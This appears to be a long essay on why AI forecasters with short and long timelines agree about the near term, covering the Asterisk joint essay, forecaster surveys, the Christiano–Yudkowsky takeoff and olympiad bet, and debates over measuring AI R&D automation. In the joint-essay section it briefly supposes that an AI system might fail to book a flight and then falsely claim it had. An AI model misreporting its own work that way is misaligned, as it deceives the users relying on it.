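Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended the CSET workshop where the two-day search for strong near-term disagreements failed. Carlini then drafted an account of what the two camps had in common, based on conversations there and elsewhere. Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen rewrote it several times until they were satisfied that it represented their views, and Asterisk published it on 12 November.

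They all expected AI systems to "saturate" most existing benchmarks within a few years, meaning that the systems would match or beat human experts on these standard tests. They thought that by 2027 or 2028 a single system, with no special tuning for each test, could do this on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, including tests of programming and machine-learning research. They said the same could be true of the ARC-AGI series of puzzles.

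They also agreed that AI might still be bad at errands. None of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI systems could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time but would not book a flight to London instead. The group thought an AI system might still get lost in the website, fail to book anything and then claim that it had. In a comment under the *AI Timelines* dialogue, someone with short timelines had likewise predicted that AI would be unreliable in the near term and become reliable only after an intelligence explosion.

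The forecasters all thought that Strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. They also thought that the world in early 2029 would probably look much as it did in 2025. AI would succeed at more tasks, people would still do most jobs, and no AI system would independently discover new science.

The two groups disagree about what these observations mean and how long they will last. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks are poor measures of the work they imitate, so a superhuman score on a programming test doesn't imply that AI can replace programmers. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree that there is a gap between test scores and usefulness but think it is smaller, and they treat some tests of research engineering as important evidence of how close AI research is to being automated. Both groups could therefore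 see the same high score and keep their views, a difficulty that also came up at the CSET workshop. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think the flaws in how AI handles errands will plausibly disappear within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take much longer. Narayanan and Kapoor also think nobody will build Strong AGI purely in a laboratory, because it will require a feedback loop with the real world, which limits how fast it can be built.

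Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, whose medians for Strong AGI were 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively, "only barely" agreed about 2029, according to the essay. Five months later, Kokotajlo and colleagues had moved their forecasts earlier. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, a slightly larger shift than Kokotajlo's. Both men's medians for AI that can match the best human specialists at nearly all mental work moved about a year and a half earlier. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* shortened their timelines slightly again in August, and the next revision, described above, forecast that AI would outdo a team of the best human researchers during 2027.

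These dates aren't fully comparable, because the milestones differ slightly from the essay's Strong AGI and because the forecasts since August have assumed that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Still, a shift of a year and a half is enough to put the shared forecast for 2029 in doubt, at least for Kokotajlo. The camps agree about the years before either expects a break, so the period of agreement shrinks when one side expects its break sooner.

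### Forecasts with numbers attached

Larger groups have given numerical forecasts for similar questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey in April and May of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. One question asked for the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any AI system would reach by the end of 2026. The best at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for the experts, 3.5 for the superforecasters and 3 for the public. (METR published a result of just over 3 hours while the survey was still open, which may have influenced late answers.)

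The forecasters also predicted when the 80% horizon would reach 8 hours. The median was 2030 for the experts, 2028 for the superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes about 1.2 doublings, the same as going from 1.5 to 3.4. So, if the two medians can be combined, the experts expected the horizon to slightly more than double in about eight months, and then take three or four years to do so again. The public expected the second step to take more than ten years. The groups' forecasts differed by half an hour for the end of the year, but by nine years for when the horizon would reach 8 hours. The forecasters seem to have extrapolated the trend for a few months and then relied on something else.

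The survey also asked about AGI, defined strictly as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as the human. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If they did, the median expert's date for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' medians were 80% and 2047.

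The experts and superforecasters therefore roughly agree about AGI as well as about 2026, so comparing them can't show whether people who disagree about AGI agree about the near term. Much of the disagreement is within each group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. Both groups could have a median of 3.4 hours even if, within each, people with early AGI dates forecast 6 hours and people with late ones forecast 2.

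Another survey suggests that individual forecasters with early and late timelines do not fully agree about the near term. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected forecasts from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, mostly on benchmark scores, risk levels and revenue at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* later split the respondents by when they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those who expected this before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who gave later dates.

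However, the difference was too small to be of much use. The two groups' average scores on the five benchmark questions differed by 0.07, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2, and a gap that size could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Forecasts also changed a great deal in response to new data. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which the previous best was 2%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement was already too low, and those who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts.

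This is only a partial test of the shared-trend explanation, because the sample contained few people with very long timelines. Half of the respondents expected human-level machines by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. AI Digest, which ran the survey, had recruited most of them through its newsletter and its posts on X. Most of the "late" group expected such machines in the 2030s, and someone like Narayanan would have been an outlier in it.

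Epoch AI also points out that a person can have long timelines without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, if they think benchmarks are weak evidence of how close human-level AI is. It calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades. Two people could expect the same unbroken trend for the next ten years and disagree about where on it the important threshold lies.

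When the trend is steep, though, moving the threshold has a fairly small effect on the forecast date. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon that he thought an Automated Coder would need from 3 years to 1 year. With a doubling time of four months, this brings the date forward by only about six months. Even raising the threshold from 1 year to 100 years would delay the date by just over two years. Forecasters can disagree by decades only if one side thinks that the trend will slow down or that no time horizon is long enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough, and its preferred method now estimates how much AI speeds up programmers.

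### Would the agreement survive stated probabilities?

A sceptic could say that the camps agreed in November 2025 because they chose wording vague enough for everyone to accept. "Possible" could mean 20% or 70%. If Narayanan and Kapoor had meant 20% when they said that AI might saturate all of those benchmarks by 2028, and the other three had meant 70%, the question would have been a good test of whose probabilities were better. The essay also went through several rounds of editing until nobody objected, which made wording that hides such differences more likely.

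Forecasters can also disagree while both saying "probably not before 2029". In the model with medians of 5 and 30 years, A gives a break within three years a 34% chance and B gives it 6.7%, a difference of 27 percentage points. If the break came, the odds would shift by a factor of 5 in A's favour. If it didn't, which both think more likely, they would shift by a factor of only about 1.4 in B's favour.

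The workshop search was also limited to *strongly held* disagreements. Its failure suggests that nobody found an event that one side thought 90% likely and the other 10%, but there may have been plenty with 60% and 30%. If the 60% is right, each of these would give about 0.28 bits of evidence on average, so a dozen independent ones would be enough for odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the side that gave 60%.

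The objection is right that the essay doesn't show that the two camps' probabilities are close, and they probably differ in useful ways on some of the statements both camps accept. Those differences are most likely to be found in the statements about errands. People who think AI could plausibly become reliable within five years must see a fair chance that it will book flights reliably by the end of 2029, and people who expect reliability to take much longer can't.

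But most of the other questions would not settle the disagreement even if forecasters stated their probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor say that saturated benchmarks would not show that the underlying work is easy to automate, so a benchmark question could separate the forecasts without changing Narayanan and Kapoor's long-run view. Where researchers did ask for numbers, the gaps were modest. The early and late groups in the 2025 survey differed but scored about the same, and even one of the best questions in Rosenberg and colleagues' study was expected to narrow the disagreement only slightly.

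Forecasters can also have the same median but disagree about the tails. Two people may both expect a time horizon of 3.5 hours at the end of the year, while one gives a 10% chance to more than 12 hours and the other gives it 1%. A time horizon above 12 hours would shift the odds by a factor of 10 toward the first person's view, but both consider that unlikely.

The five authors ended their essay by saying they were working together on metrics that would distinguish their two futures in advance. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., May 2026) proposed a new way of testing advanced systems. Its 18 authors included Narayanan, Toner and Newman, but not Kokotajlo, Lifland or Larsen.

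## Does a view that makes no distinctive near-term forecast deserve less credit?

If two people give the same forecasts for the next few years, those years can't show which of them is right about what comes after. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought a view should lose some credit for making no distinctive near-term forecast. He argued this at length with Yudkowsky in the autumn of 2021. Yudkowsky expected business as usual until the end, which left little to test beforehand. They agreed on one small bet, about a mathematics contest for school pupils.

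### Smooth or abrupt

Both men thought advanced AI could be catastrophic, but they disagreed about "takeoff", the passage from AI that is merely useful to AI far beyond human ability. Christiano expected it to be smooth, with each year stranger than the last. He made this testable by predicting that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. At 3% annual growth, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so Christiano was forecasting several years of growth unlike anything on record before the explosive part began. He gave a fast takeoff about a 30% chance.

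Yudkowsky did not expect such a four-year period. He thought having most of a capability could be worth very little, just as having 95% of the technology for an artificial bacterium doesn't give even 10% of the effect. He also thought laws would keep half-finished AI out of the economy. For example, driverless cars that can handle 99% of road situations could serve a new city designed around them, but nobody can get permission to build such a city.

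This second reason shows a weakness in the criterion, which measures AI progress only indirectly, through economic output. If regulation held output down while AI improved steadily, there would be no four-year doubling, and an observer applying the criterion would have to call the takeoff abrupt.

The criterion also takes a long time to resolve. Christiano offered a softer version for betting. He gave a better than 25% chance that real growth would exceed 10% in each of four consecutive years before 2045, because of automation and not something like recovery from a pandemic. Four years at 10% raise output by 46%, well short of doubling. Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was visibly about to end, and Christiano admitted that this was unsatisfying.

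The criterion works worst for people with short timelines. When another participant suggested that a gradual takeoff wouldn't fit into less than ten years, Christiano agreed that a takeoff within ten years would be very fast and put its median length at perhaps a year. In that case, neither man would expect the four-year doubling.

### Christiano's offer

Christiano offered to bet Yudkowsky on any topic in AI, science or technology that Yudkowsky chose, and listed areas where he expected to do better. He thought Yudkowsky overestimated how often measurable trends break and misjudged which fields have surprising breaks. He also thought Yudkowsky was too unsure that spending on AI would keep growing and that nearly all profits from AI would come from areas that had been almost as profitable in recent years. Finally, he thought Yudkowsky exaggerated DeepMind's lead over other laboratories and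 gave AI timelines that were too short.

Christiano wanted numbers because he and Yudkowsky kept arguing about the past. Yudkowsky held that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion Go player in 2016, should have surprised people who believed in gradual change. Christiano replied that he hadn't been especially surprised. Since they had not recorded opposing forecasts, each could still read the event as support for his own view, and Christiano wanted to avoid having the same conversation in five years.

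He described how a test might work. Yudkowsky would name something "crazy" and give it a 20% chance, Christiano would give it 5%, and they would collect five such events. If none of them happened, Christiano would have earned a point. The Bayes factor would be (0.95 ÷ 0.80)⁵, or about 2.4, which is 1.2 bits of evidence in Christiano's favour.

Christiano's argument for the offer was that his view of AGI came from general beliefs about how technology develops. Those beliefs also bore on everyday questions, where he expected to predict better than Yudkowsky. If Yudkowsky's view had no bearing on any near-term question where they differed, only Christiano's view risked being shown wrong by near-term events. And if they turned out to agree about the next five years, Yudkowsky would have no right to say afterwards that the world had looked just as he said it would.

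### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky answered that he and Christiano both knew how good forecasters work, so both would extrapolate straight lines for as long as they could and make similar short-term forecasts, whatever they believed about the end. He also said that they cared about different things. Christiano followed quantities such as investment in the chip-maker Intel, on which Yudkowsky had never tried to become an expert. Yudkowsky cared about what an AI system could suddenly do, which is harder to turn into a forecasting question. He thought the language model GPT-3 had been a shock, even though the standard measure of how well such models predict text had improved smoothly.

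Yudkowsky replied that after any surprise, somebody can find a measure that had been rising steadily beforehand. He expected such a curve to exist for the end of the world too, but it would help only a forecaster who had known in advance which curve to watch and which point on it mattered.

Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed this objection using the example of AlphaGo. Christiano said that Go programs had gained about one "stone" of strength a year from 1980 to 2015, and at first he put DeepMind's best system around five years ahead of that trend. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen stones as the unit because they made the jump look small. Christiano replied that the graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. But when he redid the calculation using Elo, the rating system used in chess, he got a lead of 11 years before adjustments and settled on about ten, which he agreed was "just a lot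 bigger than 5". So the system was far ahead of a genuine trend that had been published in advance.

Yudkowsky also told Christiano that he could publish his own forecast for the next five years without an opponent and get credit for whatever came true. Christiano objected that his forecasts all felt boring to him, and that if 2 out of 20 unlikely events happened, nobody could tell what this meant without someone else's probabilities for comparison.

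### Which steps hold

Christiano is right that Yudkowsky can't claim ordinary years as confirmation. But neither can Christiano, if both men forecast them.

A view need not lose credit because it makes no distinctive near-term forecast. An onlooker who starts at even odds between Yudkowsky's view and Christiano's should still be at even odds after any number of questions on which they agree. Christiano should gain credit if he passes a test, but not for being willing to take it, and an onlooker who already expected him to pass should have taken that into account. One participant accepted that Yudkowsky's model had a limited ability to make near-term forecasts and still suspected that it was right. That position is consistent, but it means the case for the model has to rest entirely on arguments and history.

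Christiano had a better argument. Suppose Yudkowsky is right that some measure always turns out to have been smooth, but nobody knows beforehand which one. Then for any particular measure, he should think a break more likely than Christiano does. His view would therefore make many near-term forecasts that differ slightly from Christiano's, and they could start betting at once. Yudkowsky had himself said that where Christiano expected trends to stay on course, he would shrug and say that they might or might not. If that meant he gave a break a 20% chance and Christiano gave it 5%, each trend that held would provide about a quarter of a bit of evidence for Christiano's view, and each break would provide two bits for Yudkowsky's.

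Yudkowsky could reply that the breaks he expects are in abilities nobody measures. Christiano's smooth trends would then not be evidence against his view, but he also couldn't count it as support if one of those trends broke.

The weakest step is the one from everyday forecasts to AGI. Suppose Christiano builds up a record on profits, spending and machine translation that favours him by 10 to 1. An onlooker must still judge whether the beliefs that produced this record are the ones that matter for takeoff. If the onlooker thinks there is a 30% chance that they are, and otherwise considers the record irrelevant, their odds on a smooth takeoff rise from even to only about 1.65 to 1. Yudkowsky would put the chance far below 30%. To him, measuring past technologies to predict AGI was like standing at the dawn of humanity and asking how high earlier species had flown. Christiano thought the history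 mattered, because almost no technology in the last few hundred years had developed the way Yudkowsky expected AGI to. They would have needed to settle this before either could say how much a run of successful bets should count as evidence about takeoff.

### The bet they found

Christiano and Yudkowsky nearly agreed on a bet about romantic chatbots. Christiano would have been pretty surprised if these earned $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion. Yudkowsky's impression was that chatbots would reach $1 billion before cars could drive themselves freely. But he also said that chatbots might already have done so in China, and that a restricted use of existing self-driving technology might earn $10 billion. Christiano said they needed far more precision than "wouldn't be especially surprised", and they never settled the terms.

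Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed more clearly about theorem-proving. Yudkowsky said he could imagine a series of shocking headlines in 2023, followed by an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. Christiano put the chance of gold in 2024 at about 1%, then revised that to 2%, and put gold by the end of 2025 at under 4%. When someone mentioned that Metaculus had a forecast of about 8% for 2025, Yudkowsky doubled it to about 16%.

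Christiano, who had been at the IMO in 2008, then looked through recent papers and found that solving four problems had been enough for gold in more years than he remembered. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* counts three such years in ten. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, published in February 2022, Christiano gave an 8% chance to an AI winning gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and 4% to one solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least 16% for gold, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%, and gave no figure for the hardest problem.

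Yudkowsky gave a 16% chance that an AI would win olympiad gold, and Christiano gave 8%. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16 ÷ 8), or one bit. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92 ÷ 84), or 0.13 bits. The expected evidence is 0.05 bits if 16% is the right probability and 0.04 if 8% is. Reaching expected odds of 10 to 1 would therefore take about 67 such independent questions if Yudkowsky's probabilities were right, and 82 if Christiano's were. Yudkowsky had warned that it would be very hard to find anything within five years to which he gave 75% and Christiano 25%. One question like that would have provided as much expected evidence as 16 to 19 questions like the olympiad one.

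Christiano had already worked out how much a larger set of bets could shift the odds between his view and Yudkowsky's. Suppose there were eight events, and Christiano gave each a 4% chance while Yudkowsky gave each 12%. If none happened, the odds would shift toward Christiano by a factor of 2. If exactly one happened, they would shift toward Yudkowsky by a factor of 1.63, which Christiano had estimated at about 1.5. On average, all eight bets together would provide about half a bit of evidence.

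Even one bit may be too much credit. A reader of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* objected that neither man had put much effort into the question, and that a win for Yudkowsky should multiply an onlooker's odds by something closer to 1.05 than 2. Christiano largely agreed. Onlookers wanted to know which man had the better model of AI, but the score compares two probabilities that each took at most a few hours' thought. Christiano raised his forecast for a gold medal from under 4% to 8% after seeing some old exam papers, and that alone halved the amount he would lose if Yudkowsky won, from two bits to one.

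He later pointed out another problem in a comment on the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He said his first estimates had been too low partly because people overestimate how hard the tasks in their own field are for machines, and partly because the bet was on the estimate Yudkowsky most disagreed with. When a forecaster offers to bet on everything, an opponent will look for the forecaster's worst estimate, so a loss there is a poor guide to how good the others are.

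### July 2025

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), scoring 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, reports that the IMO's president confirmed Google's score. OpenAI had not worked with the organisers, and three former medallists marked its proofs instead. According to a commenter in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the Manifold market's estimate of the chance of an AI gold that year had fallen from around 85% to about 40% before the news.

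Yudkowsky and Christiano had never fully agreed on the deadline. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, perhaps shown on past olympiad problems that the AI hadn't trained on. Christiano had meant an AI built before the contest that then took it. Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained on the Manifold page how he would judge the bet. The AI had to exist by 15 July, keep to the time limits and earn gold on fully correct answers alone, and its makers couldn't run a hundred separate attempts and report the best. He would have said 10% if AI companies had until the end of the year to attempt the 2025 problems, and a much higher figure if they could use any past contest. If his forecast had been 10% instead of 8%, a win for Yudkowsky would have provided 0.68 bits of evidence.

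The choice of deadline hardly mattered, because both companies reported success on the July problems within the contest's time limits. How the companies had run their systems remained in doubt. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Mowshowitz quotes, warned that a team's results could rise from bronze to gold if its leader chose the best of several answers or quietly withdrew after a failure. Christiano's rules dealt with some of these tricks, but he would have had to take the companies' word that they had followed the rules.

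The Manifold question would resolve "yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. A later commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* wrote that it resolved that way, "with Paul confirming".

Christiano did better on the forecast he held more firmly. His main worry had been that a conventional theorem-prover would win gold in an easy year, and he thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics problems that need an original idea. Problem 6 in 2025 was one of these, and neither model solved it. Mowshowitz therefore called the outcome of the bet "not super clear cut". If Yudkowsky had put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem above 4%, Christiano would have recovered a little of his loss.

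Luck played a part as well. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used a US team coach's difficulty ratings for problems since 2000. Five of the six problems in 2025 were of medium difficulty or easier, and only one other year had at least that many. Problem 6 was among the three hardest since 2000. Earlier AI systems could already solve problems like the first five. A slightly harder problem 3 might have kept both companies from winning gold and given Christiano his 0.13 bits, even though the AI systems would have been just as capable.

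### What the result did to the original dispute

Christiano wrote in advance, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a fast, abrupt "hard takeoff" from 30% to 50%. These changes would multiply the odds by 2 and about 2.3, which is enough to make the bet a real crux for him.

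Christiano also expected to learn little from the question, because he thought gold was very unlikely. For his forecasts to be consistent, four years without gold should have lowered his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 28%, and of transformative AI from 25% to just under 24%. For him, the question therefore had about 1.3% of the maximum value of information on takeoff and 0.8% on transformative AI. Yudkowsky, who gave gold a 16% chance, should have expected the result to move Christiano's forecast for a hard takeoff from 30% to 31.7% on average.

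The unlikely outcome happened, but in its weaker form. Christiano had written that if an AI won gold in only some of the four years, without being able to solve the hardest problems, he would move in the same direction but less far, so 40% and 50% are upper limits on what he had committed to. He had probably moved some of the way already, since he wrote before the contest that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. Mowshowitz observed that by July 2025 many people were well past 40% for 2040, and some gave 40% to dates like 2029.

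The result is weaker evidence about smooth and abrupt change than those planned updates suggest. Christiano himself noted that the bet had little bearing on extrapolating trends, because theorem-proving had almost no trend to extrapolate in 2022. He also noted that it had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, or whether investors pour money into AI before the takeoff, because theorem-proving was neither crowded nor lucrative. He and Yudkowsky had spent most of their time on these points. He thought that other questions did bear on them, but the two had failed to find one on which they disagreed. One reader remarked that by the time the result came, they had lost track of the models behind the disagreement.

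The way AI reached gold doesn't clearly favour either man. Google's systems scored 28 points in 2024, working for longer than the contest allows, and 35 the next year within the time limit. That resembles both ordinary annual improvement and, a year late, the sequence Yudkowsky had imagined, with striking headlines first and gold soon after.

A mathematician quoted by Mowshowitz thought AI had begun to solve problems that take people about an hour and a half just when the trend in METR's chart of time horizons would suggest. METR first published that chart in 2025, more than three years after the bet, so this is the kind of smoothness that Yudkowsky said people would always find afterwards. For anything later than 2025, though, the trend was published in advance, and two people who disagree about whether it will hold can each make a numerical forecast.

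## Why can the same result leave both sides unmoved?

People can agree that something has happened, and even that it surprised them, and still disagree about what it implies for the next twenty years. Toner and colleagues saw this repeatedly at the CSET workshop when participants discussed the automation of AI research and development (R&D). The participants had different models of how automation would proceed, so they interpreted the same data differently and often talked past each other.

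### Two forecasts and four models

Participants with strong views fell into two clusters. One expected rapid progress leading to superintelligence, and the other expected slower progress that would level off with AI still behind people in at least some key areas. Toner and colleagues cite *AI 2027* as an example of the fast view and Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay as one of the slow view.

The workshop report describes four models behind these forecasts. In the "explosion" model, AI raises research productivity by perhaps 20% at first, then by factors of 10, 100 and 1,000 as it takes over more of the work, and faster research soon removes any bottleneck. In the "fizzle" model, AI also takes over more of the work, but the research yields too little to keep the improvements compounding, so abilities level off early. In the Amdahl's law model, AI can't do some of the work, such as devising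 whole new research programmes or running data centres, and this holds back everything else. In the "expanding pie" model, researchers keep finding that further progress requires new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Research may then go very fast while people remain central to it.

Amdahl's law comes from computer science. If AI does a share f of the work s times as fast as people did, and the rest takes as long as before, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

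1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s).

For example, if AI does 60% of the work six times as fast, research goes twice as fast. Two people who disagree about what comes next could both have forecast that doubling, so it can't show which of them is right. One may think AI will eventually do all of the work, in which case the formula sets no limit on how fast research can go. The other may think a fifth of the work will always need people at their present speed, so research can never go more than five times as fast, however good AI becomes at the rest.

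### Why new data may not decide

Toner and colleagues concluded that it would be hard to use data to decide between the two clusters in advance, because each cluster's assumptions explain why things will return to its forecast after a contrary result.

At the time of the workshop, the best AI systems struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame poor software connecting the AI to the computer and expect performance to catch up once developers improved it.

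The same thing happens with results that show AI progress. Someone who expects fast progress can point out that AI is doing a growing share of research tasks, which should speed up the automation of the rest. Someone who expects slow progress can reply that these tasks are unusually easy to describe and check. If so, automating them quickly only brings researchers sooner to the tasks that AI can't do.

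Both replies are reasonable, and both concern things nobody has observed yet. If no serious bottleneck has appeared, there may be none, or research may not have reached it. Anthropic made such a judgement when it set out three scenarios for AI development. According to The Decoder, it considered a stall unlikely because it saw no flattening in the trend so far. But Anthropic also reported that human review of code had become its new bottleneck, which someone using the Amdahl's law model would expect.

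The most informative data may also come last. Toner and colleagues arrange AI research tasks on a ladder, from engineering at the bottom, through running experiments and having ideas, to setting strategy at the top. Full automation requires AI to do the tasks at the top, but there may be little data on how well it does them until shortly before full automation happens. Years of success at engineering would therefore fit both forecasts.

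Even if AI research were fully automated, people would still disagree about the effects. Some participants found it self-evident that AI capable of automating AI research would succeed at many other things. Others thought it would need costly data from each new field. They disagreed partly about sample efficiency, meaning how little data a system needs to learn a new task, and partly about how often progress in a field depends on slow experiments that researchers must do one after another.

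Toner and colleagues still thought better data would be valuable, and others have since proposed what to collect, including Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development, so measuring the speedup takes direct evidence from inside AI companies. Such evidence could show how fast research is going, but people would still need a model to predict where the research will lead.

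### Obstacles outside the AI system

Narayanan and Kapoor's model includes much more than research. *AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from a new AI ability to its social effects into four stages: developers improve the models, developers build products with them, users learn to use those products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limits, and the last can be extremely slow. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

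A laboratory breakthrough speeds up only the first stage. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the delay to come later, so neither a breakthrough nor a disappointing model like GPT-5 changes their forecast. They pay more attention to how much people use the models. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

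For the same reason, they do not treat recursive self-improvement as a crux. Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027* and wrote the AI Futures Project's reply, thinks self-improvement would affect all four stages. He argues that AI companies are lightly regulated and very good at using AI, so little prevents them from adopting their own latest models immediately. Once these companies had superintelligence, they could use it to overcome the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

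The two sides therefore disagree about whether the outside obstacles shrink as AI improves. News of recursive self-improvement would change the long-run forecast of someone who thinks AI can remove those obstacles, but would matter much less to someone who thinks it can't.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their thesis can look almost tautological, since most readers already accept that a technology has its effects when people use it. They state it anyway because opposing worldviews can each seem obvious to the people who hold them, which makes it hard to argue about one claim at a time. For example, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander replied that there was no reason for evolution on the savanna to have taken human forecasting to its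 highest possible level. But Narayanan and Kapoor count people's tools, including AI, as part of human ability, so they were not claiming a biological limit. Under their definition, better AI can also improve the human performance it is compared with.

Under that definition, an AI that beat unaided forecasters would not refute the prediction, which applies especially to teams with simple automated tools. The two sides would need to agree beforehand on which tools the human team could use. Otherwise, they might accept the same score and still disagree about who had won.

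### Why one side writes scenarios

The difference in worldviews is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor don't write scenarios. Another is that they think human choices and institutions could produce radically different futures, including one like *AI 2027*. They call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

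Kokotajlo's own record gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support. In 2021 he wrote an essay about what 2026 would look like. The two found its forecasts of the technology "eerily accurate", but he conceded to one of them that his forecasts of the social effects had, on the whole, not even got the direction right. One essay is a small sample, but it fits their claim that technical progress is easier to predict than its effects.

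Alexander fairly complains, though, that he could not get them to give a probability of transformative AI by any particular date. He guessed from their comparison with industrialisation and electricity that they might mean 50 to 100 years, but he couldn't rule out 25 or 200. Nobody can calculate a Bayes factor between *AI 2027* and a forecast without probabilities. Uncertainty about what 2045 will look like is a good reason to avoid describing it in detail, but a forecaster can give a probability for an event without describing the world around it. Their later 50-year forecast about jobs, in the joint Asterisk essay, filled only part of this gap.

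Alexander also suggests a way to make one of Narayanan and Kapoor's general claims measurable. They cite self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because developers could not safely rush the cycle of driving, collecting data and improving the system. Alexander replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay reflects how much data AI needs and not a fixed limit on learning. If AI systems came to learn unfamiliar real-world tasks from as little data as people do, this argument for slow progress would be weaker. Alexander's position would be harder to defend if they remained far less efficient despite years of rapid progress on benchmarks.

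Alexander compares the dispute to early March 2020, when some people extrapolated the growth of COVID-19 cases and others trusted the usual rule that the world changes slowly. Both groups could see the same case counts. The extrapolators were right, but he acknowledges that other alarms, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, were unfounded. The example shows that waiting for certainty can be harmful, but not which group AI forecasters should resemble.

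### Claude "leads" 26% of the work

In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, a measure of how much of the company's AI research and development was done by its AI system, Claude. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale comes from Epoch AI and runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

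Anthropic put 26% of its AI R&D work at the "leads" level in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous. The company based these figures on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI-generated work is risky.

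Before the index came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the feedback loop of AI accelerating AI research had already started and would speed up rapidly (quoted by Jang in *Underdetermination at the frontier*). With that belief, it is easy to read a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months as confirmation. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models.

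The futurist Ramez Naam read the same graph differently in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He found it impressive but stressed that it contained no cases of AI doing research autonomously. People still had to set the direction and get the AI back on track. He estimated that the feedback loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He also cited OpenAI's records of its own research, where AI working without human help could do tasks of only about 15 minutes with an 80% success rate. Based on the models' benchmark scores, one would have expected at least 4 hours. Naam accepts that the tasks were not the same, but he thinks the gap is too large for that to fully explain it.

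The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had reacted similarly to data that Anthropic published in June. In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, he wrote that the company had shown only faster coding, entirely under human control, and that AGI would need new ideas.

Part of the difficulty is that the index measures the share of the work that AI leads, while the dispute is about how fast AI improves. That share could rise a lot without AI improving much faster. Suppose the 26% was a share of working time, AI did that part instantly, and the rest took as long as before. Research would then go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74, by Amdahl's law). Any larger gain would have to come from AI helping people with the other 74%.

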